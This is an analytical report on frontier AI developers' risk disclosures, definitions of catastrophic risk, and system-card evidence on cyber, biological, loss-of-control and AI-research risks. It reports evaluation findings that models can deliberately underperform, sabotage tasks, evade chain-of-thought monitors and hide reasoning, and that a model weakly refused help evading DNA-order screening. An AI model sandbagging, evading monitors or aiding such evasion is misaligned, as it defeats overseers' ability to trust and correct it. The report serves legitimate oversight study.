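One study checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Its findings suggest that companies won't volunteer this information. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. Seventy-one reported some kind of mitigation, but companies rarely connected a mitigation to a specific risk. The number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship to how severe experts judged it to be. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but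 only two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals of the people who build or use them.

The group of thirteen is small, and it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because the study sampled only listed companies. The study is better evidence about disclosure than about safety, because a company may manage a risk it never mentions or mention one it does nothing about.

The OECD's priority for version 2.0 is to broaden participation, especially among small and medium-sized companies, by making reports simpler to complete (OECD, 2026). Participants in the first round had asked for structured options and separate questions for each role, which they expected to make reports easier to write and compare. They also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it might penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part.

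Participation has grown. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports dated 2026, ten of them from France, which had none in 2025. The 19 newcomers include the Canadian model developer Cohere, but most, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, are not known for training advanced models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported again, but nine of the original 25 organisations had not, including Amazon, which had pledged to do so. The French developer Mistral AI had also pledged a report, but none had appeared, and Meta and xAI were still absent. The simpler form has thus attracted more organisations but added little about the models most likely to pose severe risks.

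The OECD could probably meet the objection without losing its smaller participants. A company that uses AI only to answer customers' emails has few risks to list, so it could answer a question about them quickly. Saeri and colleagues propose something similar for large companies in general, with a short set of risks common to all of them and others that depend on each company's sector and role in AI.

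### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on their models' abilities and safety. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

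In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material that 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases.

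The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company that broke its promise gets the same score as one that kept it and published nothing. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that, for each indicator on weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

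The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that generated neither still received the points. Meta earned a point on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't measure the share of its promises that it kept.

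One indicator was whether companies empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. The other 14 companies may well have had capable teams, but outsiders could not tell from what they published.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make future commitments more precise and report what they did for each one, for example six months after making it. That would at least make a company's silence easier to interpret, because failing to report would break a specific promise.

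### The Seoul promise

The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. METR's December 2025 comparison covers frameworks from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so they have kept this promise. Some have since updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

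METR's comparison includes no frameworks from the other eight signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. This suggests they had not kept the promise by the end of 2025. Any of them may have published a framework in 2026, and a company that follows the EU Code may have one that only the AI Office has seen.

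A developer can publish a framework without setting measurable thresholds. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was still urging OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable. The Seoul signatories also promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in the assessment. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *Open Letter Background Information*, accuses Google of effectively ignoring both commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's Hiroshima submission of April 2025 describes testing by independent groups, but its example is an older model, Gemini 1.5, so it doesn't show whether Google met the commitments for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

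### What voluntary reporting gains and loses

The main advantage of voluntary reporting is that it can start before the law requires it. Anthropic published its first framework more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and by the time California required frameworks, legislators had a dozen examples to draw on. Voluntary schemes can also include organisations that fall largely outside the new laws. The three state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, whereas the Hiroshima reports also come from telecoms companies, consultancies and businesses that use other companies' models.

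The drawback of voluntary schemes is that a company with poor practices can decline to take part, and readers cannot tell it from a company that is merely busy. Averages across the participants therefore probably make the industry look more careful than it is. Participants also choose what to report, so a company can write at length about its committees and leave out its worst test result.

A company also faces no formal penalty for not joining a voluntary scheme or for breaking a voluntary promise. Compulsory disclosure can change companies' conduct even without other requirements. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions annually. Whether AI companies would respond similarly is uncertain, because emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe.

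California's SB 53 now bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, so it could apply to an answer on the voluntary Hiroshima form. It would not require a company to fill in the form, or to name a risk that the form does not ask about.

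## The words used for severe risk and what they cover

SB 53 bans false statements about "catastrophic risk", the EU Code requires companies to assess "systemic risk", and OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks focus on "severe harm". These terms differ in how much harm a risk must involve and which causes count.

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in popular business software and then breaks into thousands of companies. The attack causes $2 billion in damage, and nobody is hurt. Whether a model that could plausibly contribute to such an attack poses the most severe kind of risk depends on which definition is used.

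### The legal definitions

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
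- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The damage in the example is twice the required amount, but the cause doesn't qualify because the criminals are directing the attack and expert help counts only when it concerns weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarised the second item as covering an "autonomous cyberattack". If the criminals had given the model a goal and left it alone for a week, the same $2 billion would probably count. The law does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the damage would count if a person glanced at the model's work once a day.

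California requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but that term may not cover help for human hackers, so developers may not have to disclose their assessments of it. A false claim that a model is of little use to hackers might also fall outside the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. However, if a developer's own framework covers such help, the law still forbids the developer to mislead the public about whether it followed that framework.

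SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving a model and other software if the model did not contribute materially. A developer therefore cannot use the first exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

The definition changed while the bill was before the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and counted damage to "rights in money or property". In a later analysis, the threshold was 50 people and the wording was damage to, or loss of, property. The enacted law includes intangible property but doesn't specify whether sales lost during an outage count. Lost business can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack, so whether it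 counts could decide whether an attack passes $1 billion.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without such figures, as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The Code's category of cyber offence includes helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so the $2 billion attack would very probably qualify even though criminals directed it.

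### The developers' definitions

OpenAI has two definitions, and only one of them covers the attack in the example. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attack would do at most about 1% of the damage needed to meet that definition. OpenAI explained that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

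OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets the threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk. Its cyber category covers models that make large attacks easier for malicious actors, so it would include the $2 billion attack, which California's definition would probably exclude. The framework's figure of 50 covers only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The omission may not matter legally, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example and adopts the statutory definition elsewhere, but a reader who saw only the figure would misunderstand the law.

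Google builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April, it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack from 10% to 15%, it would add $100 million a year in expected harm. Google gives no figure for "significant" or "severe", so nobody outside the company can tell whether that amount is severe. If the company considered it only significant, no level in the framework would apply, because Google has tracked levels for weapons and misaligned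 models but not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic probably sets the highest bar. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, this is the term's plain meaning, and the company handles statutory definitions in separate documents. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. For novel weapons, the concern is events at least as bad as COVID-19. None of the thresholds is about cyberattacks as such, and $2 billion in damage would not destabilize global systems.

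Meta's 2025 framework listed catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The list set no minimum amount of damage and included the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, so whether the $2 billion attack met the test would depend on how much of the work the model did and whether the criminals could have managed without it. xAI's 2025 framework sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control. Hacking with a model's help belongs under malicious use.

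Researchers often write of "extreme risk" instead. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, gives as examples tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. The attack is not extreme by that standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says it is concerned with significant risks to public safety and national security, which is too general to determine whether the attack would count.

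| Term | Size of harm | Causes that count | Exclusions or limits | Is the $2 billion attack of the gravest kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Probably not, unless the model acts unsupervised or evades control |
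| Systemic risk (EU) | No figure; significant impact on the EU market | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, among others | Risks not specific to the most advanced capabilities | Very probably |
| Systemic risk (OpenAI's legal document) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Models outside the two laws | Yes |
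| Severe harm (OpenAI's own policy) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Any, in the definition itself | Smaller harms, left to other measures | No |
| Critical Capability Level (Google) | "Severe", with no figure | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; AI research | Harm expected without generative AI | Unclear |
| Catastrophic risk (Anthropic's own policy) | Existential threats or global destabilization | Thresholds for weapons, misalignment and automated research | No separate threshold for cyberattacks | No |
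| Catastrophic outcome (Meta, 2025) | No figure | Listed cyber, chemical and biological scenarios | Outcomes the model does not uniquely enable | Depends on the model's role |
| Extreme risk (Shevlane and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, for example | Any | None in the definition | No |

A company could therefore truthfully report that its model poses no catastrophic risk even if the model could help criminals do billions of dollars of damage. Readers need to know whose definition the company is using before they can interpret such a claim.

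### Abilities, outcomes and probabilities

The definitions also differ in whether they measure what a model can do, outcomes in the world, or the probability of those outcomes.

Most thresholds in safety frameworks describe a model's abilities, because developers can test those before release. OpenAI's legal document has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives as much help as public resources do, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on them given only a broad goal.

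These tiers don't correspond to amounts of damage. The criminals in the example needed an unknown flaw, which suggests a Tier 2 model. But if thousands of companies hadn't installed an old security update, a Tier 1 model might have been enough to cause the same $2 billion in damage. To predict damage from a model's abilities, a developer has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how good the victims' defences are and how well its own safeguards work.

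SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion describes an outcome. This makes it easier for the public to understand but harder to test, since no one can run the catastrophe as an experiment. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which adds a probability requirement without setting a minimum. Google's cyber level seems to describe an ability, but deciding whether a model has reached it requires estimating expected harm, which combines all three measures.

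Other industries sometimes set explicit limits on the probability of accidents. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveyed the limits used for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerated frequency ranged from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, and the level considered broadly acceptable was generally a hundred times lower. IAPS recommended that AI companies adopt verifiable limits of this kind, probably stricter than Anthropic's thresholds at the time. It also recommended limiting the absolute increase in risk over a stated baseline instead of the percentage increase, because doubling a tiny risk may be more tolerable than adding a tenth to a large one.

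The highest and lowest maximum risk limits in the literature differ by a factor of a million, so copying other industries would not by itself produce a number for AI. Companies also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses many of its conclusions as likelihoods in words. It describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in Anthropic's models as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment. These claims address probability more directly than a test score does. But to compare them with another industry's limit or another developer's report, a reader needs to know what range of numbers each phrase stands for.

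xAI's 2025 framework set limits on how the finished system behaves. For example, the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in a test. This is easy to measure, but a low score may show that the model refuses dangerous requests, not that it lacks the knowledge to help. If someone steals the model and removes its safeguards, the score no longer applies.

### Why "High" doesn't mean the same thing twice

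OpenAI and Meta define "High" risk differently, so the same model could be "High" at OpenAI and "Critical" at Meta. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" in biology means that a model gives novices enough help to create known threats. In Meta's 2025 framework, a "High" model brought people significantly closer to a catastrophic outcome but could not enable them to complete it. A model that did enable it, when nothing else could, was "Critical".

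Numbered levels are also unreliable for comparing companies. Google's "Cyber uplift level 1" is its critical threshold for cyberattacks and calls for stronger security, while OpenAI's cyber Tier 1 is the mildest of three. Labels also differ between OpenAI's own two documents. For biological and chemical weapons, the legal document defines Tier 2 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for "High".

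Thresholds with similar wording can have different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Those models could already answer some technical questions, so a new model will tend to look less dangerous against that baseline than against the other two.

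Google and Anthropic define their thresholds for automated AI research differently. One of Google's critical levels applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at the company that is improving AI, at about the same cost. A separate level applies when progress has accelerated "substantially", but Google does not specify by how much. Anthropic's threshold applies when models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. If AI made progress 60% faster, Google might correctly report a critical level while Anthropic correctly reported that its models were below its threshold.

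### Separate documents for the law

Some developers now publish one document that uses the law's terms and another that uses their own. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, and it sets out tiers for assessing models in each area. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic wants to keep it focused on the risks the company considers most important rather than expand it to address every legal obligation.

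OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must give the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

One advantage of this arrangement is that legal documents adopting SB 53's definition share a minimum standard, which makes them easier to compare than the voluntary policies. Another is that a company can keep a demanding private definition of catastrophe without using it to avoid a legal duty. The legal documents are the better place to look for the $2 billion attack, since both cover cyber offence. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the better known of Anthropic's two documents, might conclude that the company has no thresholds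 for such an attack.

Readers need to know which OpenAI document contains a promise, because that may affect whether the promise can be enforced. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California's Attorney General would have a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also fits the law's definition, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, but no court has decided this. Moving a commitment from the legal document to the voluntary one could therefore make it less enforceable, even if the wording stayed the same.

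OpenAI combines two legal terms, so if it reports that a model's systemic risk is acceptable, a reader cannot tell whether it has applied California's definition, the EU's or both. Anthropic keeps the terms separate, which is easier to follow, although "catastrophic risk" still has different meanings in its voluntary policy and in California law.

### Should everyone use the same terms?

Engineers in other fields settled much of their vocabulary long ago. The International Organization for Standardization's guide to safety defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and standards for many kinds of product build on that definition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares AI developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. Under such standards, an organisation should set its criteria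 for acceptable risk before evaluating a particular risk. A developer following this approach would have to state how much harm it considers severe before seeing its test results, which would make it harder to adjust the definition to suit a release.

Some materials for a common vocabulary already exist. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that any company may copy and fill in. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October that a confidential federal bill drafted by Anthropic used California's threshold of $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic does not use this definition in its own policy.

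Developers have a serious argument for not defining some terms precisely. Google writes in its framework that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Both Google and OpenAI call their work on harmful manipulation exploratory. A fixed test could become useless within months if models learned to pass it without being safe, or if researchers discovered a danger it did not cover.

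Legal definitions can also be slow to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. If human-directed cyberattacks turn out to be the most damaging use of AI, the legislature will have to identify that gap in the definition without this review.

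Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of flexibility is that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomed the new tracked levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The scientific uncertainty is mostly about how to test models and how to turn test results into probabilities, so developers have much less reason to leave the size of harm undefined. Google could say whether $2 billion in damage is severe without better science, and Anthropic could attach rough numbers to "very unlikely" while admitting they are judgements. Developers could agree now on amounts of harm, baselines and the meaning of probability words, and leave the choice of tests open until the science improves.

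## Which risks the reports cover and what evidence they give

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all address cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but they publish very different kinds of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic released system cards in November for their newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. Google's reports cover Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Meta's covers Muse Spark and xAI's covers Grok 4.20, all of which are older than the companies' current flagships (Gemini 4, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7). Some of the differences may therefore reflect the age of the documents.

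### OpenAI's evidence on cyberattacks

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the evidence for this rating, it means that the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed this rating from those included only for information.

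One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the security patch and the software from before and after the patch, but no working attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts and earns full marks if it runs such code in any of them. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort.

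OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because the model's training data probably included descriptions of old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different V8 flaw recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. This is better evidence than the perfect score, which the next model could not exceed even if it were more dangerous.

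Other tests measured narrower skills. One set of 262 tasks involved working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra, with four tries at each task, solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Astra also broke through 10 of 22 targets modelled on the software OpenAI uses to contain its own models, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone.

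The most direct evidence for the Critical rating comes from two attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate run, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the software's maintainers but did not publish the products' names or configurations.

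Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, including some that involved attacking browsers, phones and cloud databases, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or more copies of itself. But the difference matters because the Critical level depends on what a model can do to well-protected systems, and readers can't tell what explains the difference without knowing what the targets were. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later gave the rating some outside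 support. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had no planted way in, although the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards.

OpenAI designed its safeguards to address criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors conversations, and can make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. A new system reads the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes if it detects severe misalignment. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it also planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first.

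OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Its leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which the card summarizes. Readers can therefore examine the evidence of danger in detail but must take part of the case for safety on trust.

### The other four developers on cyberattacks

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic's main safeguard is thus to control who gets the less restricted version.

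In the card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. These abilities matched or exceeded those of Claude Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the card, including ExploitBench and a test of finding flaws in the Firefox browser.

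Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so readers can learn that the model is better at hacking than its predecessors but not what level of skill would require stronger protection. The 5.2 card reports cyber results in a different chapter from the tests that the policy calls for. Anthropic restricts Mythos anyway, so the gap is more in its written rules than in its conduct. Its separate framework for complying with SB 53 does have cyber tiers, and its cards would be easier to judge if they placed each model in one of those tiers.

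Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) looks at how AI could change the cost of a cyberattack. Staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step had cost, and considered how much foreseeable AI progress could reduce those costs. This fits Google's focus on expected harm, because cheaper attacks are likely to be more common. But without a figure for "severe" harm, outsiders cannot tell from this method how large a reduction in cost would be too much.

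Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Google sets the alert threshold below the level at which it considers a model seriously dangerous, so reporting it has the advantage of showing readers that a model is getting close. Google explains on its *Frontier Safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards only summarize them, so anyone who reads just the card will miss much of the evidence.

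Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. It concludes that using the model in the Meta AI assistant presents "acceptable levels of residual risks" in all three areas. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reaches a similar conclusion for a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, finding that these additions did not change which risk thresholds applied.

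Residual risk is arguably what the public cares about most, but it depends on both a model's abilities and the quality of its safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards and a dangerous model with excellent ones could both be "acceptable", but only the dangerous model would become a serious threat if someone stole it and removed its safeguards. OpenAI's Critical rating describes the model's abilities separately from its safeguards, so readers can see how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed.

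xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses "dual-use" abilities, which can serve good or bad ends, in cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It helps to check whether each result concerns the model's knowledge or its refusals.

All of these companies write about cyberattacks, but their conclusions are not directly comparable because OpenAI rates abilities, Google compares abilities with a level based on expected harm, and Meta judges the risk left after safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

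Even when two companies report scores on the same test, the scores may not show which model is better at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench, but OpenAI changed its scoring and computing setup between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which slightly raised the scores. For another test, OpenAI replaced the public grading program with its own after finding that the original misjudged some answers. These changes probably made the results more accurate, but they also made them harder to compare across companies.

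### Biological weapons

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical weapons, the level at which a model can help a novice create a known threat. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests for that level and slightly better on tests for "Critical". Mowshowitz doubts that Astra has reached "Critical" but is not very confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

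SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found no distinct jump in biological ability. But SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model for several weeks before its release, found a problem with the safeguards. When it asked for help evading the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material, an early version of the model rarely refused if OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that check conversations. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, and versions with all the public safeguards refused throughout. Because the results varied with the model version and the safeguards, a report should specify which version each test used and which safeguards were on.

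Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 in two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Thirteen of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

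Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz agreed. The low feasibility scores support this conclusion. The figures on time saved are weaker evidence because they are people's estimates of how they would have done without the model. A trial with a control group, like the novice trial described at the start, would measure that difference directly. Mowshowitz objected, however, that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of higher result would have crossed the threshold, so readers can see that the model has improved but can't tell how close it came.

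### Loss of control

Evidence about loss of control is harder to interpret, because a model that would deceive its developer may also behave well in tests. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent improvement.

However, OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to be evasive. Still, they weaken every reassuring score in the card to some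 extent, including those on cyberattacks and biology. They also matter for the safeguards, because one of the main monitors works partly by reading the chain of thought.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, argues that OpenAI doesn't sufficiently justify some of its claims about alignment. One claim concerns hidden messages in the model's reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence of these and suggested that the model might only be able to evade monitors on tasks that need little reasoning. Finding no hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none, particularly if the model has become better at hiding things. The commentary also treats some of the model's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment section, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

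Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words rather than numbers. In the 5.1 card, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The increase still shows that real incidents can affect the company's official view.

Meta added loss of control to its framework this year and, in the announcement, called it one of the most severe and emerging risks, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes tests of whether the model's actions match its beliefs and whether it acknowledges past misbehaviour, as well as interviews with the model before deployment. Interviews may reveal strange attitudes, but a deceptive model could give reassuring answers, so interviews need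 to be backed by tests of the model's behaviour. Google's framework includes a level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. This is one of Google's new tracked levels, which are below the critical ones.

### Automated AI research

AI that can do AI research could speed up every other risk, and critics have the most to dispute in what the companies report about it. OpenAI tests for this ability with tasks from its own work. One test uses 41 real bugs from internal experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of the "High" level.

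In other tests, the model has to improve the training of a small language model or the software that runs on OpenAI's own hardware. In one, it has five hours and a single high-end chip to train a basic open-source model to do well on a benchmark. A score of zero means no improvement, and a score of one means matching the version that the open-source model's developers trained to follow instructions. OpenAI cautioned that success on a similar test, which used a small training setup, doesn't show that a model could design and run the largest training projects.

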